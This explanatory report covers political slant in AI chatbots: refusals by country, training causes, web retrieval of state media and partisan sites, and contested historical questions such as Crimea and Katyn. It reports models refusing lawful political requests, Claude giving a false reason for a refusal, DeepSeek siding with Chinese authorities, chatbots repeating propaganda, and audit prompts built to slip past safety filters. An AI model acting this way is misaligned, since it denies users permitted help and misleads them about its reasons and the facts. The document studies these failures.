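The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so the laws of Thailand or Saudi Arabia did not apply. They also switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters, which makes it more likely that the refusals came from the models themselves. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused, so developers can evidently avoid the difference. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study covered only ten places. After allowing for differences between models and places, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for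 the restrictive group, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.

Models give unreliable explanations for their refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and wrote that it could not criticise "any other political leader" in this way either. It then produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the Thai king.

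The models may be responding to how sensitive or dangerous a subject seems, rather than to local law. Taiwan does not punish such criticism, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four places that allow it. The models also refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get someone arrested.

If so, the refusals depend on both stages of training. A model learns in pretraining that protest is dangerous in Saudi Arabia, and then learns in post-training not to help with dangerous things. Nobody would have to intend for a Saudi exile in Brisbane to get less help with a lawful protest than a British republican does. The Oversight Board lists training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, but does not claim to know the actual cause.

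The models did not generally approve of the governments they declined to criticise. The researchers also asked for yes-or-no opinions, which the models refused to give 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive governments. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest against the restrictive ones, but 57% of those replies mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for the permissive group. On China, however, DeepSeek-V3.2 sided with the authorities in all 60 of its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of 56.

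### Data or post-training

Experiments on pretraining and post-training support compatible explanations of political slant, although the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* presents them as rivals. Bladon and Bent compared models that shared their pretraining but differed in post-training. Waight and colleagues changed the text used to train Llama and kept the post-training the same. The answers changed in both experiments, which shows that either stage can create a slant. Neither experiment can show that the stage it held constant has no effect.

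The studies also measure different things, and a model's result on one measure does not predict its result on another. A small Qwen 2.5 model was by far the most favourable to China in the forced choice between countries. In the descriptions of political figures, a larger Qwen 2.5 model was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe for a Chinese model. These results are compatible because picking a side in an imaginary border incident is a different task from writing a short biography, so any claim that a model is "pro-China" needs to specify the task.

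Whether pretraining or a later stage is the likelier source depends on the behaviour. Refusals come mostly from post-training or filters, since a base model only continues text and is unlikely to produce an apology. Differences between a model's Chinese and English answers probably come more from the pretraining text, at least in American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to reward praise of the Chinese government, especially only in Chinese. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 already had a lean on the left–right scale before post-training, so base models can have political leanings even though those in the test of country preferences were nearly neutral.

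The image tests by Yang and colleagues are consistent with a combination of causes. Chinese prompts raised state-aligned framing from 7.1% to 18.7% in the Chinese models and from 1.6% to 6.4% in the others. Prompt language therefore mattered in both groups, and the Chinese models had higher rates in both languages. The size of the gap between the two groups is uncertain, because the Chinese models' overall rate was 3.2 times the others' by one LLM judge's ratings but only 1.6 times by another's.

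No study has measured how much each stage contributes. A direct test would be to train one model on two different collections of text, give each version two kinds of post-training, and ask all four resulting models the same questions. Bladon and Bent suggest an easier step: testing OLMo, an open model whose developers publish copies saved at successive stages of training. That could show when a preference appears in OLMo, but only the companies that develop GPT, Claude and DeepSeek can run the same test on those models.

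## Answers built from live web searches

With retrieval, a chatbot writes its answer from pages it finds when the user asks a question. Newly published pages can therefore slant its answers overnight, while a slant in the model's weights lasts until the developer retrains the model.

### From a question to a cited answer

In retrieval, software usually turns the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine ranks the pages in its index for each query. The software then adds a few of the top pages, or passages from them, to the model's prompt. The model writes an answer from this material, usually with links to the pages.

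A search query often keeps the assumptions in the user's question, which can slant the results. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. If someone asks why Ukraine bombed the monastery, the query may match those outlets' articles better than accurate ones. A model can still correct the premise. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which all six chatbots did so. The query's language matters too. Li and colleagues cite research showing that multilingual retrieval systems favour pages in that language or in languages with plenty of text online.

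Many systems rank pages by their similarity to the query. In their experiment, Li and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn each article and question into a list of numbers, then retrieved the articles with the highest cosine similarity to the question. Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in subject and wording, but not whether either is true. An article that repeats a rumour in the same words as the user's question can outrank a careful report on the same event.

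A search engine can also rank only the pages it can read. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that paywalls and crawler blocks, which keep many newspapers out of training data, therefore favour state media in live search too. The imbalance matters more in retrieval because the model reads only a handful of pages. If eight out of ten come from one government's outlets, even a faithful summary of all ten will lean towards that government.

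A model can pass on a slant by keeping a source's wording. In the articles that Li and colleagues collected, Russian state-controlled media wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and Ukrainian state-controlled media wrote that Russia annexed it. A model that copies either phrase without naming the source presents one government's position as fact.

Naming the source helps only if the chatbot also explains what kind of source it is. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek, answering in Mandarin, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. When NPR and NewsGuard asked about a similar petition,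 ChatGPT wrote that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

The links do not always show where a statement came from. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Google replied that a summary sometimes draws on several pages. When the cited pages do not support a claim, outsiders cannot tell whether it came from another search result or from the model's weights.

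### State media and disputed territories

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of pages affects a model's answers. They used BorderLines, a set of 720 questions in many languages about 251 disputed territories. The questions about Crimea, for example, are in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The model must choose which claimant country the territory belongs to. The researchers compared answers given without retrieval, with Wikipedia pages and with state media pages.

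They calculated three scores. Factual agreement is the share of territories for which the model's English answer matches Wikipedia's. Consistency is how often two answers about the same territory, in different languages, name the same country. The language gap is (C − N) / N, where C is the agreement with Wikipedia when the question is in the controlling country's language, and N is the average agreement in the other claimants' languages.

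Suppose country X controls an island that countries Y and Z also claim, and Wikipedia assigns it to X. A model names X in English, in X's language and in Z's language, but names Y in Y's language. Its English answer matches Wikipedia, so factual agreement is 100%. Three of the six possible pairs of answers agree, so consistency is 50%. C is 100% and N is 50%, so the language gap is (100 − 50) / 50, or 100%. Testing the model only in English would miss the disagreement.

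The researchers gave each of four models state media either in English, which they treat as aimed at foreigners, or in other languages, which they treat as aimed at a country's own citizens. The pages came either from all the claimants or only from the country whose language the question was in. The last setup imitates a language such as Turkmen, in which a single government supplies much of the text.

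These choices produced 16 settings. Compared with no retrieval, retrieval from state media lowered factual agreement in eight of them, made little difference in six and raised it in two. Retrieval from Wikipedia raised it in seven of eight settings, but that comparison favours Wikipedia because it supplied both the retrieved pages and the answers counted as correct.

The answers differed most between languages when the model read only one country's English-language outlets. For two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R 35B, agreement with Wikipedia was then more than twice as high in the controlling country's language as in the other claimants' languages, a gap of over 100%. This may be because governments write more one-sidedly for foreigners, or because models follow English text more readily. Li and colleagues think both are likely, but did not measure how much each contributes.

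With both kinds of state media, pooling the rival claimants' outlets led every model to give the same answer in more languages and reduced the language gap. It also produced the lowest factual agreement, measured by how often the models' English answers matched Wikipedia's. A developer who measured only consistency across languages would have missed this decline.

A shared pool can also be unbalanced. For a separate comparison of Russian and Ukrainian coverage, Li and colleagues had 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the factual statements on most of the Crimea-related topics. If a system simply retrieves the closest matches, nearly all of them could come from Russian outlets.

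The experiment shows that retrieved pages can change an answer, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens today. It left out independent newspapers, which an ordinary search would also return. The four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were also old, dating from 2024. Li and colleagues kept them so that they could compare the results with their own earlier work.

### The Pravda network

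Some researchers believe that Russia is trying to influence what chatbots find. Their main example is Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news outlet, reports that the network only republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

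The network publishes a great deal of text for very few readers, which suggests that it is writing for software. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, calls this practice "LLM grooming". In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models, and reports finding the network's pages in Common Crawl. The text can therefore reach a model through pretraining as well as through live searches.

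A NewsGuard audit in March 2025 made the network widely known. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argued instead that chatbots cite Pravda sites because they find nothing better. Reliable sources have published little on some subjects, called data voids, so a search returns whatever else exists. On this account, the number of Pravda articles matters little. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

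In April 2025, researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in Britain and in Switzerland, and got 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, five closely followed obscure claims on Pravda sites, and three concerned false claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 were replies to NewsGuard's questions, 20 to the questions based on obscure claims, and none to the questions about widely debunked claims.

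This fits the data-void explanation, although the comparison rests on only three questions. The results also show that citing a bad source and repeating a falsehood are different failures. Copilot gave nearly all the answers with Pravda links, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. But about a third of the other answers with Pravda links presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

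The explanations are compatible, because publishing in bulk should work best where little else exists, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. Their experiment tested whether the network succeeds, so it can't show what its owners intend. They also warn that the people running Kremlin campaigns tend to exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets, so the huge number of articles is weak evidence that the network has a large effect.

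A shortage of reliable pages isn't the only reason chatbots cite state media. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested four chatbots and found twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources in answers about peace talks as in answers about Ukrainian refugees. Peace talks receive plenty of coverage, but questions about them often call for the Russian government's position. Russian state media are an obvious place to find it, so some of those citations may have been appropriate.

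NewsGuard also audited chatbots every month on false claims in the news. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the rate of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero as chatbots began to search the web for current events. The near doubling overstates the decline in accuracy, because the share of questions answered without the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Leaving out refusals, the rate of false answers rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%.

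### Larger tests in 2026

Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a much larger test in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine. It put each question to five leading models, about three times per model, and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Repeating questions matters because a model can give different answers to the same question. In the experiment by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini's verdict on a false claim changed in about 17% of comparisons between repeated answers.

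Greene and Shapiro measured how often a response supported a Kremlin narrative, how often it presented the Kremlin's perspective without correction, and how often it cited a Kremlin-linked site. Even when the question was drawn from a narrative that propagandists were promoting, fewer than 10% of responses agreed with the narrative. The rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the responses that presented the Kremlin's perspective also questioned it. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but they cited reliable news sources far more often.

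No model was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. These results support distinguishing between citing a source and endorsing its claims.

NPR and NewsGuard ran a smaller test in July 2026 but covered more countries. For each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, they wrote one neutral question about whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions and debunked the narratives in about three-quarters of their 180 answers.

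For comparison, NPR put the same questions to four search engines. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim. An AI answer failed in this comparison only if it did not challenge the claim at all. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries usually debunked the claim and Microsoft Bing's usually did not, though Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions.

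The chatbots linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines did. This suggests that they did better by judging pages more critically rather than by avoiding state media. Claude, however, cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or a lack of reliable pages may have caused both the citations and the mistakes.

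In a working paper that NPR describes, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once the articles enter its training data.

NPR and NewsGuard asked questions only in English, so their results may not hold in languages with fewer reliable sources. Greene and Shapiro, working with the University of Pennsylvania, found that every major commercial model did much worse on questions about American voting rules when asked in Spanish.

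### Why the audits report such different rates

Published failure rates run from 5% to 90%, and much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 30% of answers to questions about obscure rumours and in 2% of answers to ordinary questions. An audit using only rumour questions would produce a failure rate of 30%. If a tenth of the questions were about rumours and the rest were ordinary, the rate would be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%. Both rates are correct, but only the second could describe everyday use, and only if about a tenth of users' questions are about obscure rumours.

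A report by the British think tank Demos shows how questions can favour a particular source. According to Euronews (2026), the researchers drew 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a pro-Russian outlet under EU sanctions. Chatbots cited the outlet's propaganda, including a claim that Ukraine used dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Since the questions came from the outlet's own articles, its pages were likely to be among the closest matches. The test shows that sanctions do not keep an outlet out of chatbot answers, but it does not measure how often users see the outlet there.

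Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. NPR's overall results counted muddled answers as failures, even when they contained a useful warning. For example, Meta AI repeated a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. NPR's stricter standard makes sense because many readers would have stopped by then, but it produces a higher failure rate than a test that gives credit for every caveat.

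Some audits count citations instead of false claims. FDD found that major chatbots cited propaganda aligned with the interests of America's adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts. But an answer can cite a state outlet to report or refute a government's position.

The highest figure combines several kinds of failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. The headline "wrong 90% of the time" is therefore misleading, since at least 54% of the answers failed only because of their slant or sources. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, explains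 that citing a foreign state-controlled outlet could count as a flaw.

With 30 questions per chatbot, a result of 75% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The true uncertainty in NPR's test is probably larger because each narrative supplied two related questions. Small differences are therefore an unsafe basis for ranking chatbots. Using thousands of questions reduces this error but does not correct for an unrepresentative selection.

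*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), an earlier version of the paper by Greene and Shapiro, criticises previous audits for asking few questions, not explaining how they chose them and ignoring variation between responses. Their method addresses all three problems, and their results are the best available evidence on how often leading models repeat Kremlin narratives. Small audits are still useful for finding particular failures, which developers can then fix. Google fairly objected that users rarely ask the questions NPR used, but only the companies know what users ask. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data on this.

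### Partisan sites that look like local news

Domestic political groups, like foreign governments, can exploit a shortage of reliable pages. In the United States, such groups publish websites that resemble local newspapers. Critics call them "pink slime". NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots about elections that these sites had covered, and published the audit in Politico Magazine in September 2026 as *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan.

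Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the rates for each chatbot:

| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

If each chatbot gave 24 answers, the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is 17 answers to 7, which is large enough to take seriously. The gaps in the middle of the table are only an answer or two. NewsGuard chose questions linked to six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, so the overall rate does not measure how often an ordinary question about an election leads to such a site. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that shows its news source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, which gives it a commercial interest in the result.

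Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard points out that the left-leaning networks published much more often during the period. The imbalance could therefore come from the number of pages available to the search engine, even if the models had no preference for either side.

In Alaska's Senate race, American Independent Media owned a site called The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, owned The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent. A voter who saw only the names in a chatbot's answer would have little chance of telling the sites apart. In 7.7% of the answers in NewsGuard's audit, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text, although other links sometimes followed.

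NewsGuard recorded which sites the chatbots cited, but not whether voters believed the answers. The cited information was not necessarily false. But an accurate article from a political group can still cover only one candidate's failings, so voters also need to know who published it.

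## Why some historical questions have no single correct answer

Reliable sources can correct a wrong date or an invented quotation, but they can't settle every question a user asks about the past. One question often contains several that need different kinds of answers.

One example is whether the Soviet famine of 1932–33 was a genocide of Ukrainians. The evidence shows that millions of people starved while the state kept seizing grain. The death toll is known only within a range, because officials failed to register many deaths and demographers have to work from censuses. Most recent estimates for Ukraine are between about 2.5 million and 5 million. Better records would narrow that range, but even without them some figures are more likely than others.

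Questions about causes are harder to settle, because historians have to judge what would have happened otherwise. Most agree that state policy, not just the weather, caused the mass deaths in the Soviet famine of 1932–33. They disagree about how far Stalin meant to target Ukrainians in particular. New documents could change that debate, but few leaders write down their motives.

Applying the word "genocide" also requires a definition. The UN's 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy, at least in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. It leaves out political and economic groups, so it would cover starving people for being Ukrainian but not for resisting collective farms. Two historians who accept the same documents can therefore disagree because one uses the Convention and the other a broader definition. Assigning blame requires a moral standard, for instance when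 judging local officials who took grain because they feared for their own lives. Legal status depends on further rules, such as those on whether a 1948 convention can apply to acts committed in 1932.

### Essentially contested concepts

Some disputes about words continue after everyone agrees on the facts. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives the example of a painting. People who disagree about whether it was painted in oils can examine the paint, because they agree on what "oils" means. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may have different standards for art, and examining the canvas won't tell them which to use.

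Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if using it properly "inevitably involves endless disputes". People use such a concept to express approval of an achievement that has several parts, which they can rank differently. Nobody can say in advance what will count as that achievement when circumstances change. Each side also knows that others use the word differently and partly understands why.

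Democracy is one of Gallie's examples. It can mean mainly that citizens can choose and remove their government, that they all have an equal chance of reaching political office, or that they continuously take part in political life. Someone who puts participation first may judge a one-party state more kindly than someone who puts elections first. ChatGPT's reply in Chinese, that whether China is a democracy depends on the definition, therefore has respectable support in philosophy. Gallie even thought that Westerners were confused when they treated the power to remove governments as an absolute requirement.

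But the reply is incomplete. It is a fact that Chinese citizens cannot vote their national government out of office. How much real influence they have between elections is also partly a question of fact. Gallie's argument applies to how people rank the parts of democracy, but a government must still show that it has at least some of them.

Gallie himself raised the main criticism of the theory, which is that a dispute may go on for years simply because people are confused. He imagines a bowling game that has no scores or judges, in which supporters call whichever team they think plays best "the champions". One team specialises in speed and another in direction. A critic could say that one side is competing at fast bowling and the other at straight bowling, so they have nothing to argue about and using two words instead of one would end the dispute.

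Gallie replies with two further conditions. The teams must all have learned the game from the same original team or tradition, whose authority they accept. It must also be plausible that their rivalry maintains or improves the quality of play. For democracy, the common source is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and many opposing movements claim to draw on the French Revolution. *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) develops this idea and treats such disputes as contests over who owns a historical tradition. Two parties that both call themselves democratic would then be arguing about the same thing, which is who is the heir to that tradition.

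The condition about a common tradition is more convincing than the one about useful rivalry. Gallie concedes that competition over the word "democracy" might only inflame conflicts between nations, and he leaves the matter open. Neither condition is easy to apply to a particular quarrel. A simpler check is to replace the disputed word with plain descriptions. One person might say a country has elections, meaning for village councils, while another says it doesn't, meaning for the national parliament. Their argument ends when they explain what they mean. If they agree on every description and still disagree about whether the country deserves to be called democratic, they have different values.

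Gallie thinks an argument can carry weight even with people it fails to convert, and can give someone who is wavering a good reason to change sides, so he does not conclude that all answers are equally good. He hoped that people who recognised a concept as contested would take their opponents' arguments more seriously. He also saw a danger that people who lost hope of persuading everyone might turn to force.

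### Who invented it

The question "Who invented the radio?" may have more than one correct answer, because researchers often make the same discovery independently, as Merton (1963) explains in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 cases by 1922, and Merton puts the number on record in the thousands. He argues that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, and enough people are working on a problem, a solution becomes almost inevitable. The theory itself is an example, since different writers had been rediscovering it for centuries.

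In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton made the bolder claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made by only one person are the exceptions that need explaining. A list of repeated discoveries cannot establish that. Merton cautions that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely.

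Merton notes that scientists sometimes publish a discovery that nobody notices until someone else makes it again. The "discoverer" could therefore be the first person to find something, the first to publish it, or the one whose work others built on.

Who discovered oxygen depends on what counts as discovery. Carl Wilhelm Scheele prepared the gas first but published late. Joseph Priestley produced it in 1774 without understanding what it was, and by 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had recognised it as a distinct gas. The historian Thomas Kuhn discusses their rival claims in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to *Scientific Discovery*, Kuhn concluded that one can say only that the discovery took place between 1774 and 1777, and that naming a single discoverer is largely arbitrary. Even those dates depend on Kuhn's choice to set Scheele aside for publishing too late to influence the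 others. The answer is no longer arbitrary once someone has chosen a standard for what counts as discovery.

National pride adds to the disagreement. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 disputes in which different countries claim an invention or discovery. Russia honours Alexander Popov with an annual Radio Day, while Italy credits Guglielmo Marconi. Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895. Marconi applied for a patent in 1896 and turned radio into a business. Each has a good claim, but by a different standard. Chatbots name Popov more often when the question is in Russian.

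A question about who invented something can have a correct answer if it states a standard, such as who did it first. Bi Sheng printed with movable type in China four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg did in Germany, so Bi Sheng was the earlier of the two. An argument for Gutenberg has to use another standard, such as influence on European printing. Guey and colleagues write that such questions have no hidden correct answers, and that a culture's choice of inventor is a fact about the culture. This is true of whom a culture honors with holidays and statues, but it is too strong for questions that state a standard.

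Governments can also promote a claim. Guey and colleagues describe the Soviet campaign for Popov as a textbook case of manufacturing credit. Popov's demonstration was real, but the number of Soviet publications that called him the inventor of radio is not evidence that he was.

### Whose is Crimea?

The question of which country Crimea belongs to could be about who governs it, who has the legal right to govern it, or what its people want. In BorderLines, the set of questions that Li and colleagues used in their retrieval experiment, a model must name one country, and the questions don't specify which of these is meant.

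Russia has governed Crimea since 2014. The European Court of Human Rights dated Russian control from 27 February of that year, more than two weeks before the referendum on joining Russia. The Russian government first denied that its soldiers were involved and later admitted that they were.

Sovereignty over Crimea is a legal question. Russia recognised Ukraine's borders, which included Crimea, in agreements during the 1990s, and the UN Charter forbids states to take territory by force. Russia argues that Crimeans exercised their right to self-determination, and cites Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia. Most international lawyers reject this argument because international law gives the people of a region no general right to secede, and because Russian troops had already taken control when Crimeans voted.

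On 15 March 2014, 13 of the 15 members of the UN Security Council supported a draft resolution declaring that the referendum in Crimea could have no validity. China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Twelve days later the General Assembly adopted a similar resolution by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. That resolution does not bind states, and governments vote for political reasons as well as legal ones. The votes show how little support Russia's position had, but the case for Ukrainian sovereignty rests on the UN Charter and the agreements, not on how many governments voted for it.

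Officials certainly announced that 96.77% of voters in Crimea's referendum of 16 March chose to join Russia, but the figure's accuracy is much less certain because the vote took place under military control and without credible international monitoring. The ballot offered a choice between joining Russia and restoring a 1992 constitution that gave Crimea more autonomy within Ukraine, with no option to keep the status quo. Later surveys suggested that most residents did support joining Russia, although people may be careful about what they tell pollsters under a new government.

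Even an accurate count would not have transferred sovereignty under Ukrainian law, which requires a nationwide referendum to change the country's borders. Whether the people of a region should be able to leave a state is a separate question about values. People who agree on the facts disagree about it in Scotland and Catalonia too.

State media often answer several of these questions with a single word. Li and colleagues used language models to extract factual statements from Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets. They then had another model compare the two sides' coverage without being told which country each set came from, although the content must often have made it obvious. The English-language articles differed like this:

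| Subject | Russian outlets | Ukrainian outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control in 2014 | Crimea "rejoined Russia" | Russia "annexed" Crimea |
| Referendum | 96–97% support for "reunification" | A vote under pressure from the Russian military |
| Sergey Aksyonov, Crimea's leader | His official title and policies | Head of a "puppet government" |
| Mejlis, a representative body of the Crimean Tatars | Allegations of extremism and a legal ban | Legitimate representatives under occupation |
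| Kerch Strait bridge | Technical details and progress of construction | A link to "illegally-annexed" territory |

The researchers had told the extracting model to keep facts and discard opinions, yet both "rejoined" and "annexed" remained. "Rejoined" is the more misleading word. It has some historical basis, since Crimea belonged to Soviet Russia until 1954, but it suggests a voluntary and lawful return. "Annexed" correctly describes Russia's incorporation of the territory, and it usually suggests illegality, which matches the better-supported legal view.

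Russian and Ukrainian outlets both reported that in November 2018 Russia stopped three Ukrainian vessels near the Kerch Strait and detained more than 20 sailors. Russian outlets added that the ships had illegally crossed the Russian border, while Ukrainian outlets emphasised that Russian ships had opened fire. Where the border lies depends partly on who owns Crimea, so the Russian outlets were assuming an answer about sovereignty as well as reporting the ships' position.

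Li and colleagues also tested which yes-or-no questions best distinguish English articles about Crimea from Russian outlets from those from Ukrainian outlets. Their method selects the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about an article's country of origin. It measures this uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each country. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 1 when the two countries are equally likely and 0.47 when one has a probability of 90%. For 93.9% of the sampled articles, the method selected the question of whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia. This is good evidence that the outlets differ consistently on the peninsula's status. However, the method had only 19 questions to select from, all written by a language model, so it may have missed other differences.

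An outlet's choice of subjects matters as well as its wording. In articles written in Russian and Ukrainian, Russian outlets supplied 96.0% of the statements about the Kerch Strait bridge, and Ukrainian outlets supplied 68.1% of those about the Mejlis. Each side supplied almost the same total number of statements, so the gaps mostly reflect what the outlets chose to cover. A reader could get a one-sided picture of Crimea even if every statement were accurate.

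### When a government denies a documented event

Disagreement about secession is genuine, but a government can also create an apparent dispute by denying that something happened or that it was responsible. Gallie's theory does not apply to such denials. Who shot a group of prisoners is a factual question, like whether a painter used oils. The answer doesn't change when an official rejects it, or when state media repeat the denial so often that it becomes common in a model's training data.

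Three tests help distinguish a real dispute from a manufactured one: whether independent researchers can use the archives, whether historians in different countries reach the same conclusion, and whether the state punishes people who reject its account. The Katyn massacre is a useful case for trying these tests because historians now know who was responsible.

In the spring of 1940 the Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish officers, policemen and other prisoners, several thousand of them in the Katyn forest in western Russia. German occupiers announced in April 1943 that they had found graves there. The Soviet government blamed Germany, and a Soviet commission dated the killings to 1941, when German troops held the area. Soviet leaders kept to this account until 1990. In 1992 Russia released the proposal to shoot the prisoners, which Stalin had signed.

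For most of those 50 years, the archive test could only raise suspicion. The Soviet government controlled the evidence and kept its archives closed, but governments also close archives for reasons other than hiding guilt. Investigators therefore had to rely on the graves. The latest letters and newspapers on the bodies dated from the spring of 1940, before the German invasion, which pointed to the Soviet Union. The bullets were German-made, which seemed to implicate Germany until investigators established that it had exported such ammunition to the Soviet Union.

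Agreement is less informative when dissent is punished. Censors in communist Poland forbade writers to blame the Soviet Union for the Katyn massacre, so agreement among Polish publications was not evidence of who was guilty. Censorship also distorts comparisons between countries. A worldwide count of historians' views in 1970 would have found them divided between blaming the Soviet Union and blaming Nazi Germany. Soviet guilt had much stronger support among historians who were free to accept either account, and a committee of the US Congress had reached that conclusion in 1952.

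But political freedom did not guarantee honesty. During the war, the British and American governments played down the evidence to protect their alliance with Stalin. The accurate accusation had come from Nazi Germany, which was murdering millions of people and lying about it, so anyone who judged the accusation only by its source would have wrongly rejected it.

A government can also punish people for disputing a true account. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, and the Holocaust is among the most thoroughly documented crimes in history. Such a law makes agreement within the country weaker evidence, but it does not show that the official account is false. Researchers then have to look at the documents and at work from places where historians can publish either conclusion. Agreement between countries is also weaker evidence if all the historians rely on the same few documents.

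The tests work worst for recent events, when archives are still closed and historians have had little time to compare evidence. They also cannot settle the parts of a question that depend on definitions. Polish officials have called Katyn a genocide, and Russian prosecutors have rejected that classification. Lawyers can disagree about whether the killers meant to destroy part of a national group, as the Genocide Convention requires, without disputing who did the killing.

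## What happens when a model must give one answer

A chatbot that can write a paragraph can explain that Russia governs Crimea and that most states regard it as part of Ukraine. But often the answer has to be shorter, because the user wants a single word, a smart speaker reads out one sentence, or a researcher's questionnaire accepts only "agree" or "disagree". The model then gives only one of the many answers it might have given, and how that answer is selected affects both what users learn and what researchers measure.

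### From probabilities to one reply

To write a reply, the software picks one of the model's possible next tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, the software picks that token with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum covers every token the model could choose. At T = 1 the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged. Below 1 it widens the gaps between them, and as T approaches 0 the software picks the likeliest token every time.

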